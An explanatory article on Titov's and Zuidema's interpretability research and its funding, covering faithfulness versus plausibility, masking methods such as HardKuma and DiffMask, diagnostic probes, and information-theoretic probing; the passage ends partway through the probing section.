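# Ivan Titov and Willem Zuidema's interpretability research in Edinburgh and Amsterdam

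## The two research groups, their funding and the problem of faithful explanations

Ivan Titov and Willem Zuidema research natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Titov is a professor at the Universities of Edinburgh and Amsterdam. Zuidema, who also goes by Jelle, is an associate professor in Amsterdam. Each leads a group that works on interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs.

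Nobody writes down the rules that a neural network follows. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs match the examples, and the network then returns answers without showing how it reached them. An answer can be correct even when the method behind it is bad. This worry extends well beyond language. In *Veni grant for Ana Lucic* (2026), which announced a project on networks that forecast weather and predict the properties of molecules, the University of Amsterdam warned that a model can be right for the wrong reasons. Explanations of a network's answers can also be wrong, and people sometimes find the wrong ones entirely convincing.

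### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation of a network's output can be false even when most people would accept it. For example, a network that sorts film reviews into positive and negative might label "Pixar's latest has a wonderful story" as positive, and a separate tool might explain this by highlighting the word "wonderful". But if nearly every Pixar review in the training data was favourable, the network may have come to rely on the studio's name instead. In that case, the output would turn negative if the review named another studio, but would stay the same if "wonderful" were removed.

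*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Highlighting "wonderful" is plausible but unfaithful, while many readers would find it odd to highlight "Pixar", even though that would be faithful. Highlighting is a simple form of *attribution*, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to a prediction. An accurate attribution here would give "Pixar" nearly all of the score.

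Plausibility is fairly easy to measure. Researchers can ask people to judge the explanation, or compare the highlighted words with the words people would have picked themselves. Faithfulness is much harder to measure, since nobody has a known correct account of what happened inside the network to check the explanation against. Researchers have to test it indirectly, by changing the input or the network's internals and watching the output, and every such test relies on assumptions. For instance, a review with a word crossed out is a slightly strange sentence, and the output may change because of the strangeness as much as the missing word. Using human approval as a stand-in for faithfulness would reward the wrong explanation in the Pixar case.

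A *hidden state* is the vector, or list of numbers, that a network computes for a word or time step between input and output. The hidden state for "Pixar" might contain several hundred numbers, none of them labelled. A *recurrent network* processes a text one word at a time and passes its hidden state from each word to the next, so the vector has to retain anything the network needs from the start of a sentence. A *transformer*, the design behind today's large language models, processes words in a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new hidden state for every word by mixing in information from other words, a step known as attention. After a few layers, the vector at the position of "Pixar" may contain information from the whole review, so it is risky to treat a score for that position as a score for the word.

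### Two groups in one institute

Both group leaders belong to the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Logic, Language and Computation (ILLC). Titov wrote his doctoral thesis in Geneva on probabilistic models for parsing, the automatic analysis of sentence structure, then worked in Illinois and led a research group at Saarland University in Germany. He has held posts in Amsterdam since 2013 and in Edinburgh since 2017. He also directs Edinburgh's doctoral training centre in NLP and its unit of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers.

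Titov has written interpretability papers with several recurring co-authors, above all Wilker Aziz, a colleague in Amsterdam. Titov, Aziz and Jasmijn Bastings built classifiers that select a rationale, a short part of the text that is enough for the prediction. Nicola De Cao was the lead author of DiffMask, a method that learns which inputs a trained model does not need. Elena Voita and Titov proposed measuring in bits how easily a property can be extracted from hidden states. More recently, Pedro Ferreira, a doctoral student of Titov and Aziz, has studied whether the reasoning that language models write out matches what drove their answers.

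Zuidema came to interpretability from linguistics and the evolution of language. He has a 2005 doctorate from Edinburgh and worked for a time in a behavioural biology group in Leiden. He now directs the Cognition, Language and Computation lab at the ILLC. His work on neural networks goes back to a 2008 paper on parsing, and he says his early interest in them came from wanting to understand how people process language. In 2016 he, Sara Veldhoen and Dieuwke Hupkes introduced diagnostic classifiers, small models trained to predict a chosen property from another model's hidden states. He and Samira Abnar later devised attention rollout, which estimates how much of each input word reaches each position in a transformer's upper layers. Jaap Jumelet worked with Zuidema and Hupkes on contextual decomposition, a way to separate the effect of one phrase on a network from the effect of everything else.

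Some researchers have worked with both groups. Hupkes, who did her doctorate in Zuidema's circle, wrote a 2023 paper with Titov and Verna Dankers on what translation models memorise. Phong Le co-wrote papers with Zuidema on tree-shaped neural networks and then became a postdoctoral researcher under Titov. Titov and Zuidema seem to have published little or nothing together. The University of Amsterdam's *Prof. dr. I.A. (Ivan) Titov* page lists no papers with Zuidema for 2020, 2021 or 2023 to 2025.

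### Who paid for the work

The funding amounts below come from the ILLC's project database, including its *Finished Projects*. The amount for the BroadSem grant comes from CORDIS, the European Commission's public record of the research it funds. The Dutch Research Council (NWO) awards personal grants called Veni, Vidi and Vici to researchers at successive career stages.

| Grant | Leader | Paid by | Amount in euro | Dates |
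|---|---|---|---|---|
| BroadSem | Titov | European Union (European Research Council) | 1,289,942.50 to Edinburgh and 167,242.50 to Amsterdam | 2016–2022 |
| GoURMET, Amsterdam's share | Aziz | European Union (Horizon 2020) | 500,000 | 2019–2022 |
| Vidi | Titov | NWO | 800,000 | 2015–2022 |
| Vici | Titov | NWO | 1,500,000 | 2022–2028 |
| SAP research grant | Titov | SAP | 400,000 | 2016–2022 |
| Booking.com research grant | Aziz and Titov | Booking.com | 354,308 | 2021–2027 |
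| Veni | Zuidema | NWO | 208,000 | 2007–2011 |
| InDeep | Zuidema | NWO | 1,900,000, plus 107,655 for management | 2021–2027 |

On Titov's side, hardly any of this money was explicitly for interpretability. BroadSem, a Starting Grant from the European Research Council, funded work on semantic parsers, which turn a text into a formal representation of its meaning. The plan was to learn such representations mostly from text that nobody had labelled by hand. According to the ILLC's announcement, the Vidi grant had almost the same goal. Yet the publications in CORDIS's *Induction of Broad-Coverage Semantic Parsers* include the paper on rationales, DiffMask, a version of DiffMask for networks that operate on graphs, and the work with Voita on measuring hidden states in bits. The listing shows only that the group reported these papers to its funder, and other grants may have paid for part of the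 work. Still, much of Titov's best-known interpretability work evidently developed within a parsing project. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4*, BroadSem's last reporting period ended on 30 April 2022.

According to CORDIS, GoURMET was a European project on machine translation for languages with little training text, with the BBC and the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle as the intended users. Van der Kreeft, Sariisik and colleagues report that it began in January 2019 with five partners and an end date of 30 June 2022. Titov co-wrote the project's short description, *Global Under-Resourced Media Translation (GoURMET)* (Birch, Haddow and colleagues, 2019), but Aziz led the Amsterdam share, so the project is weak evidence of Titov's own priorities.

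The Vici is the largest of Titov's Dutch grants and is still running. The University of Amsterdam (2022) announced it on 15 March 2022, saying that deep learning systems fail on tasks even slightly different from the one they were trained for. Titov proposed making networks "think through language" so that they find solutions that carry over to new tasks, as human solutions do. The announced aim was better generalisation and did not include interpretability.

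Companies paid for some of the doctoral students. The ILLC lists De Cao under the SAP grant and Ferreira under the one from Booking.com. Booking.com also backs the Mercury Machine Learning Lab, a five-year collaboration with the University of Amsterdam and Delft University of Technology that has six doctoral researchers, according to ICAI's *Mercury Machine Learning Lab*. The lab's job advertisement, *6 PhD and 1 Postdoc Positions in Machine Learning*, included one position under Titov and Aziz, on training language models that generalise better. Ferreira probably took this post, although the ILLC calls the grant "Booking.com Lab B.Rain".

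All the grants that the ILLC lists under Zuidema's leadership are Dutch. Hupkes did her doctorate within Language in Interaction, a national programme of 27.6 million euro in which Zuidema was one of many participants. He leads InDeep ("Interpreting Deep Learning Models for Text and Sound"), the only large grant in either group whose declared subject is interpretability. InterpretingDL's *InDeep* puts the funding at 2 million euro from the Dutch National Research Agenda, which NWO runs, and lists nine principal investigators at five Dutch universities. Ten outside partners contribute in kind, including the telecoms company KPN, the consultancy Deloitte and the music service Chordify. The project was originally due to end in mid-2026, but the ILLC now gives August 2027 as the end date.

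InDeep groups its research by the purpose of the explanation. In "justification" tasks, the explanation should give users meaningful feedback, for example when software searches legal or medical documents. "Augmentation" tasks use interpretability techniques to improve a model with outside knowledge, as in machine translation or music recommendation. In "interaction" tasks, users influence the system themselves, for instance by adapting a speech recogniser to an accent it handles badly. According to Radboud University's *InDeep*, the core of the project is finding out which classes of application require which techniques.

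Explanations must meet different demands in these tasks. If a doctor relies on highlighted passages to decide whether to trust a search result, an unfaithful highlight does direct harm, and the doctor can't easily notice it. Engineers who use an explanation to improve a translation system can at least check whether the translations got better.

### What the two leaders want from explanations

Titov and Zuidema both spoke on the purpose of interpretability in December 2025. The first occasion was a workshop in Groningen around the doctoral defence of Gabriele Sarti, InDeep's first doctoral candidate to finish. Titov's talk there was titled "Why Do Interpretability Research? From Frustration to Actionability", according to InDeep's *Events*. The published programme gives no abstract, and the title alone does not establish his position. In writing, Titov says his research aims to make language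 models trustworthy, robust, interpretable and controllable.

The term "actionability" was already in use by then. Sarti's dissertation has "actionable interpretability" in its title, and in July 2025 Ferreira received an award at a workshop with that name at ICML, a large machine learning conference. The fullest definition came some months after Titov's talk, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* by Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), a group that does not include Titov. They define actionability as the extent to which findings make possible concrete decisions and interventions outside interpretability research. They argue that the field has enough methods but lacks criteria for judging them.

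By that standard, finding that the film-review classifier depends on "Pixar" would have little value until somebody rebalanced the training data and checked that the errors went away. This test differs from faithfulness, since a faithful explanation may not lead to any repair, and an unfaithful one may prompt a useful repair by luck. But someone who relies on an unfaithful explanation to fix a model will usually fix the wrong thing, so actionability seems unlikely to replace faithfulness altogether.

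Zuidema spoke at a masterclass that InDeep gave at Deloitte's Amsterdam office. His talk, "Too Much Information", was about how to produce explanations that are both comprehensible and faithful when the input or output is very large. InDeep reports that the speakers, including Zuidema, discussed trade-offs between the two qualities. For example, a printout of every multiplication a network performed would be perfectly faithful but unusable, while three highlighted words are easy to understand but leave out nearly everything the network did. Comprehensibility also differs from plausibility, since a person can understand an explanation without believing it.

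Titov lists among his current research topics the faithfulness of chain-of-thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. He also lists research on how to edit the knowledge stored in such models without retraining, how to remove it, and what models memorise. Zuidema's latest research, according to BrIAS's *Willem Zuidema*, concerns speech models, the societal impact of AI and "concept bottlenecks", networks that must first predict a set of human-named concepts and then derive the answer from them. The problem of quantity is acute in speech, where a second of audio commonly consists of 16,000 measurements. Researchers therefore have to decide what counts as a part of the input before they can score the parts. In August 2025 InDeep researchers presented a paper at Interspeech, a speech technology conference, on how reliable attribution methods are for speech classification.

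## Finding the words a model needs by learning to mask the rest

Suppose a film-review classifier returns the same label for the single word "Pixar" as for the whole review. This shows that "Pixar" is enough to produce the label, but not that the classifier ignored the other words when it had them. Titov's group developed two methods around this kind of test. In both, a neural network learns to produce a *mask*, a set of on/off values that keeps some inputs and blanks out the rest. One method trains a new classifier that reads only the selected words. The other, DiffMask, learns which inputs can be masked without changing the output of an already trained model.

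### A classifier that reads only selected words

Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, trained two networks together. The first, the selector, reads the whole text and gives every word a value between 0 and 1. The model multiplies each word's vector by its value, which removes any word with value 0. The second network predicts the label from the remaining words, called the rationale. Tao Lei, Regina Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola introduced this design in 2016 with strict on/off choices.

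A selector that makes on/off choices is hard to train. Networks learn by using gradients, which measure how a tiny change to each of the network's numbers would change the error, to adjust those numbers. A tiny change in the selector almost never changes an on/off choice, so there is no gradient to follow. Lei and colleagues used REINFORCE, an algorithm that samples masks at random and makes the successful ones more likely, but its gradient estimates are noisy and training is slow.

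Bastings and colleagues replaced the on/off choice with a random variable that can be exactly 0, exactly 1 or anything in between. They called its distribution HardKuma. It starts from the Kumaraswamy distribution, which covers the numbers strictly between 0 and 1 and has two shape parameters, a and b. The selector outputs a pair of these for each word. The probability of drawing a number no larger than k is

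$$F(k) = 1-(1-k^a)^b$$

The next step stretches the range to run from slightly below 0 to slightly above 1. Clipping then turns every negative number into 0 and every number above 1 into 1. Each draw is a smooth function of a and b except at the two clipping points, which a draw almost never hits exactly, so gradients can pass through.

For example, take a = b = 0.5 and stretch the range to (-0.1, 1.1), which is 1.2 wide. The stretched value is 0 where k = 0.1/1.2 and 1 where k = 1.1/1.2, so

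$$P(0)=F\left(\tfrac{0.1}{1.2}\right)\approx 0.157, \qquad P(1)=1-F\left(\tfrac{1.1}{1.2}\right)\approx 0.206$$

The other 0.637 of the probability lies in between. A word with one of these values counts as kept, since even a faint copy of its vector gives the classifier information. Each word therefore has a 0.843 chance of being kept, so the model keeps an average of 8.4 out of ten such words.

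Because this expected number has an exact, smooth formula, training can steer it towards a target, such as 10% of the text:

$$\max_{\lambda}\;\min_{\text{networks}}\;\; \text{error}+\lambda\,(\text{expected share kept}-\text{target share})$$

The multiplier λ sets the penalty for each word the selector keeps. It rises while the selector keeps more than the target and falls when it keeps less. Lei and colleagues fixed this penalty in advance, so getting a rationale of the desired length took trial and error. A second penalty, on the number of switches between kept and dropped words, favours unbroken phrases.

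Bastings and colleagues tested the model on 220,000 beer reviews with separate ratings for look, smell and palate. They measured precision, the share of selected words that lay in passages people had marked as relevant. HardKuma reached 98.1% for look, 96.8% for smell and 89.8% for palate. Lei and colleagues' method, which selected about as much text, reached 96.3%, 95.1% and 80.2%. On film-review sentences with five grades of sentiment, HardKuma got 45.84% right using about 40% of the text. The on/off method got 42.22% right, and a classifier that used all the text got 47.4%. Most words that HardKuma dropped were neutral in sentiment.

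These figures show that using short rationales reduces accuracy only slightly and that people would mostly agree with the rationales. Agreement with people shows that a rationale is plausible, but the argument that it is faithful depends on the model's design. A word with value 0 cannot reach the classifier, so it cannot have affected the classifier's output.

### How a selector can pass on the answer

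The selector reads every word, and training rewards it for whatever makes the classifier correct. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a selector that works out the sentiment itself, then selects the first word if the answer is positive and the first two if it is negative. The classifier would only have to count the words to be as accurate as the selector's hidden decision, and the rationale would explain nothing. A less obvious version would pass on the three most positive or most negative words, and that rationale would look reasonable.

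In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call a rationale that carries such a code a Trojan explanation. They also describe a "dominant selector", which decides from one phrase but passes a different one to the classifier. In the Pixar case, the selector could recognise the studio and pass on only "wonderful". The classifier would then depend on "wonderful", although the system as a whole depended on "Pixar".

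Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that training can favour such codes. Their result applies to selectors and classifiers trained together with a penalty for each selected feature. If the input fully determines the label, and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution selects at most one feature. They trained a method called L2X to select a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and it classified 96.0% of the images correctly. One pixel contains almost no information about a digit, so its position must have encoded the answer. HardKuma also trains its two networks together. Its target rate keeps the rationale from shrinking to one word, but a longer rationale has more room for a code.

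Whether this happens in practice is less clear. Jacovi and Goldberg trained another network to predict the Bastings model's decisions from the mask alone. It was right 62.8% of the time on two-way film sentiment, where chance is 50%, and 42.4% of the time on four-way news topics, where chance is 25%. They concede that this doesn't prove the classifier uses the signal. The mask could be predictive for other reasons, for instance because negative opinions take more words. Classifiers commonly exceed 90% on this sentiment data, so a mask that yields 62.8% probably carries only a small part of the decision. However, this test would miss a code in the words themselves.

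Zheng and colleagues looked at stability instead. They swapped single words for near-synonyms, such as "story" for "narrative", and kept the cases where the prediction stayed the same. About a third of these swaps changed the HardKuma rationale, and over 70% of the changes fell on words other than the swapped one. For the older REINFORCE model, 23% of swaps changed the rationale. Graduate students who had seen ten examples matched rationales to sentences correctly in 45 of 80 cases, about as often as if they had guessed. These results don't demonstrate a code, but they do show that the selector's choice of words is hard to explain.

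The main responses changed the training. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) introduced FRESH, which trains the selector and then the classifier, so that the two can't learn a shared code. In Jacovi and Goldberg's test, FRESH masks alone gave 52.2% on film sentiment, close to chance, but still 35.4% on news topics. Jethani and colleagues train the classifier on randomly masked inputs, so that it can't learn what a particular selection pattern means. Retraining a classifier on the selector's own masks, a common way to evaluate explanations, brings the problem back because, as *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) points out, the new classifier can learn the class from the shape of the mask.

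### DiffMask and the problem of hindsight

In *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) used similar random masks to explain a model whose parameters stay fixed. They started from *erasure*, which looks for the smallest part of the input that preserves the model's output. Erasure has a clear objective, but a text of n words has 2ⁿ subsets, far too many to try when the text is long.

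Erasure can mislead even when the search is perfect. De Cao and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether a row of digits contains more 8s than 1s. Erasure reduces any row judged to have more 8s to a single 8, since one 8 is more than no 1s. Yet the network is right more than 99% of the time on the full rows, which it could hardly manage without counting both digits. They call this error *hindsight bias*. An input may be dispensable once the answer is known, even though the model had to process it to reach that answer.

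DiffMask tries to avoid the bias by predicting the mask from the model's own hidden states. At each layer, a small classifier uses the hidden states up to that point to mark each word as keep or drop. A word stays only if every layer's classifier so far has marked it as keep. The method then runs the original model on the masked text and compares its output with the original output.

Blanking a word out with zeros would assume that a vector of zeros means nothing to the model, which may be false. DiffMask therefore learns a baseline vector b to put in place of every dropped word. It trains b and the parameters φ of the voting classifiers together, to solve

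$$\min_{\phi,\,b}\;\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}[z_i\neq 0]\quad\text{subject to}\quad D\big[f(x)\,\|\,f(\hat{x})\big]\leq m\;\;\text{for every text } x$$

Here f is the fixed model, x is the original text, x̂ is the masked text, and zᵢ is the mask value of word i. The double sum counts the words that remain. D measures how far apart the model's outputs on x and x̂ are, and m is the largest difference allowed. HardKuma's training minimises error while limiting the number of words kept, whereas DiffMask's minimises the number of words kept while limiting the change in output.

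The same voting classifiers have to work for every text in the training set, so they can't find a mask for one text by trial and error. When De Cao and colleagues instead fitted a separate mask to each example, the results again looked like those of erasure.

### Tests of DiffMask, with and without a known answer

De Cao and colleagues could work out the correct explanation for the digit network, which is rarely possible. Its first layer combines each digit with the question, and a recurrent layer then reads along the row. A plot of the hidden states showed the digits in the question clearly separated from the others, so the first layer must pick out those digits for the recurrent layer to count. A correct attribution to the hidden states should therefore give equal credit to every 8 and every 1. DiffMask's average divergence from this answer was 0.00, where 0 means perfect agreement. Erasure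 and integrated gradients, a popular gradient-based method, both scored 0.27, and two methods that inject noise scored 0.18 and 0.24.

DiffMask also kept every digit when it was given only the input layer, where the network has not yet combined the digits with the question. This is good evidence that the voting classifiers weren't solving the task by themselves. But each hidden state in this network has only two numbers, so the result is weak evidence that DiffMask would work on a model with hundreds of millions of parameters.

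The larger test used a 24-layer version of BERT, a widely used transformer, which they had trained to answer questions about a passage. One question was where the Broncos, an American football team, practised for the Super Bowl. According to the passage, they practised at Stanford University and stayed at the Santa Clara Marriott. Erasure keeps little besides the answer and drops even the question. DiffMask keeps the question, the word for practising and the other names that could have been answers, and it discards the hotel only after 13 to 16 layers. Across the whole validation set of questions kept out of training, the model's answer stayed the same in more than 90% of cases, even when the upper layers' votes had removed over 95% of the words.

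With a 12-layer BERT for film sentiment, DiffMask removed 46.3% of the words, and the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, changed only from 37.9% to 38.3%. Adjectives and nouns mattered most. The markers that open and close the text were unnecessary as inputs, but their hidden states were among the most important, which a heatmap over the input words alone would not show. The network probably collects information from the sentence in those states.

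De Cao and colleagues refused to score DiffMask's faithfulness against human annotations. Annotators mark the words that matter for solving the task, but a model may solve it in some other way. The correct explanation depends on the model as well as the data, and annotators can't see how the model makes its predictions. Besides, explanations are often used to find a model's defects, which tend to be the cases where it doesn't behave as people do. The argument is sound, and it applies equally to the beer-review precision figures that Titov and Aziz had reported a year earlier.

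### Unfamiliar inputs and a predictor that may compute too much

Keeping the model fixed prevents the selector and classifier from developing a code between them. But as Jethani and colleagues note, a model trained on complete inputs must then process inputs with parts missing, and its output on those may mean little.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that training data determines how a model treats ordinary sentences, but its treatment of blanked-out ones depends partly on accidents such as its random starting weights. An explanation built on blanks will reflect those accidents. In their experiments on film reviews, replacing random words with zero vectors lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than replacing the same words with the mask token it knew from its original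 training. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) reports that masking-based faithfulness scores also differ dramatically between models with the same architecture and similar accuracy.

DiffMask's learned baseline should disturb the model's output less than zeros do, since training picks the vector that disturbs it least. But the baseline still isn't a real word, and it might preserve the output for reasons unrelated to the missing words. Hase and colleagues propose adding randomly masked copies to the model's training data. This raised accuracy by up to 22.9 points on masked text and lowered it by only 0.7 points on ordinary text. But it produces a different model, so it doesn't help someone who needs to explain the one already in use. *LIME-LLM* (2026) avoids blanks by having a language model fill the gaps with fluent text, so researchers evidently don't regard the problem as solved.

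Hase and colleagues also tried a learned mask predictor, the broad family that includes DiffMask, but dropped it because it did far worse than other methods in early experiments. But their measures give high scores to small sets of words that preserve the model's confidence. The single 8 is an excellent explanation by that standard, so a poor score is weak evidence against a method designed to avoid hindsight bias.

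A separate worry is that the voting classifiers, like diagnostic classifiers (also called probes), may combine information in ways that the model never does. The hotel result shows only that a small network can predict from the hidden states at layers 13 to 16 that the hotel is dispensable. The model itself may still use the hotel's hidden state in later layers. Each voting classifier has only one hidden layer, which limits how much it can compute on its own, and the digit test is reassuring, but neither rules out this problem for BERT.

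### From words to single neurons

The group next applied masks to individual neurons, the single numbers within a hidden state. De Cao, Schmid and colleagues studied a recurrent language model with 1,300 neurons in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (2021). Their method learns which few neurons to overwrite, and with what values, to switch the model from a singular verb to a plural one or from "he" to "she". A penalty discourages changes to the model's other predictions. Hupkes, from Zuidema's circle, was a co-author.

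Overwriting about five neurons at the subject of the sentence flipped the verb in 88.8% of cases, and overwriting about six flipped the pronoun in 95.8%. When the changes were made at every word, overwriting three or four neurons was enough to flip the verb in 99.3% of cases and the pronoun in 100%. The search found two number-related neurons that earlier researchers had identified by testing neurons one at a time, as well as others. It took half an hour, compared with 3.6 hours for a REINFORCE search of similar accuracy.

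Changing these neurons changes the verb, which is causal evidence that a probe cannot give. It shows that these neurons can control the verb, but the model may normally rely on other neurons as well. Some of the learned values are also extreme. To force a singular verb, the method set one neuron to -1.00, the limit of its range, and ordinary sentences may never produce that value.

*RAVEL*, a later benchmark by Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), includes masks of this kind. It cites De Cao's papers among the sources for "differential binary masking" but uses a different penalty on mask size. The benchmark tests whether a method can change one fact in the language model Llama 2, such as the continent of Paris, without disturbing another, such as its language. Masking scored 52.2 and 49.8 out of 100 on the two test splits, while distributed alignment search, which looks for directions that run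 across many neurons, scored 56.5 and 57.3. Some facts are apparently spread over neurons in a way that on/off choices can't separate.

Masks do better at finding which components of a model carry out a task. Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025), in *MIB*, found that attribution and mask optimisation were the best methods for this, while distributed alignment search was again the best at locating specific concepts. The benchmark was then used in a shared competition, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that non-linear methods, which do not include on/off masks, brought substantial further gains in locating concepts.

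### Training classifiers to agree with people

*Explanation regularisation* is a way to train a classifier to use the words that people consider important. It adds a second penalty to training for any mismatch between the classifier's attribution scores and the words people marked. According to *ER-Test* (2022), the hope is that the classifier will then follow human reasoning and cope better with unfamiliar data.

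Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, checked whether such classifiers really rely more on the marked words. They trained on film-review sentences and repeated each experiment with 15 random seeds. When the penalty used top-layer attention, agreement between that attention and the human rationales rose from 35.6 to 78.6 out of 100. But agreement measured with DecompX, an attribution method that covers all the layers and was not used in training, was 58.5 before and 58.4 after. The classifier had learned to focus its top-layer attention on the right words, while the computation in the layers below stayed much the same.

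Accuracy on a different set of film reviews rose from 91.0 to 93.1, mainly because fewer runs went badly wrong. Greater reliance on the marked words can't explain the gain if that reliance hardly changed. Ferreira and colleagues then required close agreement under attention rollout, Abnar and Zuidema's method, which tracks attention through every layer. This time the score from a version of DecompX rose sharply, from 57.5 to 81.3, but accuracy on the other reviews fell to 89.6. In these tests, which covered only sentiment and a single pretrained model, the classifiers that relied most on the words people chose did worse on new text.

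## Reading information from hidden states with trained classifiers

Years before DiffMask, Zuidema's group trained classifiers on hidden states, called diagnostic classifiers or probes, to find out what a network keeps track of. If a probe can tell from the hidden states for new sentences whether the subject is plural, those states must contain information about the subject's number. Probes have become one of the most common tools in interpretability, though researchers still disagree about what a successful probe proves.

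### Two ways to do a sum

Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) extended their 2016 workshop paper in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*. They trained recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time, to solve bracketed addition and subtraction problems with whole numbers from -10 to 10. Gated recurrent unit networks performed better than the other type, and most of them handled problems with nine numbers after training on problems with at most seven. Each of their hidden states had only 15 values.

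Correct answers don't reveal the procedure behind them. A recursive solver works out each bracket separately and sets the unfinished total aside until the bracket closes. A cumulative solver keeps a single running total and remembers only whether the brackets so far mean that the next number should be added or subtracted. For "five minus ((two minus three) plus seven)", the two solvers hold these values:

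| Symbol just read | Recursive solver | Cumulative solver |
|---|---|---|
| five | 5 | 5 |
| two | 2 | 3 |
| three | -1 | 6 |
| seven | 6 | -1 |
| last bracket | -1 | -1 |

After "three", the recursive solver holds the value of the current bracket, 2 - 3 = -1, while the cumulative solver holds the running total, 5 - 2 + 3 = 6.

Hupkes and colleagues trained one probe to predict the recursive values from the hidden states and another to predict the cumulative values. Both probes were linear, so they only took a weighted sum of the 15 numbers in the hidden state and could do little arithmetic of their own. On 5,000 sums of nine numbers, the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the cumulative values and 0.52 with the recursive ones. Another probe predicted whether the network should be adding or subtracting, and was right 93% of the time on sums of this length. The two solvers sometimes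 hold the same number, as they do after "five", so the 0.52 correlation doesn't show that the network was partly recursive.

The cumulative account failed on right-branching sums such as 5 - (2 - (3 - 7)), where the probes had low accuracy, although they were very accurate on left-branching sums such as ((5 - 2) - 3) - 7. Right-branching sums should be easier for a true cumulative solver, because all the brackets close at the end and it never has to retrieve an earlier sign. The predicted totals also changed smoothly where the real running total jumps. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the network only roughly follows the cumulative procedure, and suggested that a version with more gradual updates would fit better.

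They also acknowledged similar methods from the same period. Yossi Adi and colleagues had trained classifiers to predict a sentence's properties from its vector, and Lieke Gelderloos and Grzegorz Chrupała had analysed the layers of a network that learned language from images.

### Information that a model contains but may not use

A probe is a second network, so its success shows only that it can extract the property from the first network's hidden states. The first network may not use that property. For example, a film-review classifier's hidden states might reveal the review's length even if length never affects the label. An explanation of the label that mentioned length would then be unfaithful, however accurate the probe. Hupkes and colleagues themselves warned that more complex classifiers might infer features that the network doesn't use.

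The Amsterdam group changed the hidden states to see whether the output changed too. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) tested whether a recurrent language model with two layers of 650 units gave a higher probability to the correct form of a verb when several words separated the verb from its subject. They trained probes to predict from the model's internal states whether the verb should be singular or plural. Averaged over word positions, the probe on the second layer's hidden state was right 90% of the time in sentences where the model preferred the correct verb form, and 62% of the time where the model preferred the wrong one. In the sentences the model got wrong, the singular/plural information was often already corrupted at the subject, well before the verb.

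Giulianelli and colleagues therefore paused the model just after the subject. They applied the probes, compared the predictions with the correct answer, and calculated how a small change to each value in the model's states would reduce the probes' error. They then shifted the states slightly in that direction and ran the model on the rest of the sentence as usual. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the unaltered model gave "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests". After the change, "suggests" was more probable, while the probabilities of the words in between barely changed.

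Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense sentences, in which random words of the same grammatical kind replaced the originals. The test set had only 41 ordinary and 369 nonsense sentences, so these are net gains of three and 18 sentences. The nonsense sentences are the better evidence. The effect also lasted until the verb and spread to parts of the network that were not directly altered.

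This makes it hard to argue that the probes had found an irrelevant pattern. But the model may normally rely on other information as well, as with De Cao and colleagues' neurons. Zuidema's group later also used contextual decomposition, which doesn't need a second classifier.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

A strong enough classifier might also learn the task from its own training labels, with little help from the structure of the hidden states. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. In their part-of-speech tagging task, each word gets one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always be an adverb. Since these tags follow no rule of language, a probe can learn them only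 by memorising each word's tag.

Hewitt and Liang tried this on ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%. The larger probe's extra 0.1 points on real tags may therefore reflect its greater capacity to memorise. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between real and random accuracy *selectivity*, and recommend probes with high selectivity. When they cut the hidden layer to ten units, accuracy on random tags fell to 80.6%, while accuracy on real tags barely fell.

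Selectivity can also change conclusions about the model. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself. If so, accuracy on random tags depends on the hidden states as well as the probe, which weakens the test. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions the assumption that only the probe can account for success on random labels.

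### Counting bits instead of correct answers

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure of how much effort the probe needs. Suppose a sender has a set of hidden states and their labels, and a receiver has only the hidden states. The description length is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels. A probe reduces this number, because a label to which it gives probability p takes only log₂(1/p) bits. A label with probability ½ takes one bit, and a near-certain label takes almost none. But the receiver doesn't have the trained probe, so the sender must transmit that as well, and a probe that has memorised thousands of arbitrary tags takes many bits to send.

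The *variational code* sends the probe explicitly:

$$L_{\text{var}}=\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha)}_{\text{cost of the probe}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\Big[\sum_{i}\log_2\tfrac{1}{p(y_i\mid x_i,\,\theta)}\Big]}_{\text{cost of the labels}}$$

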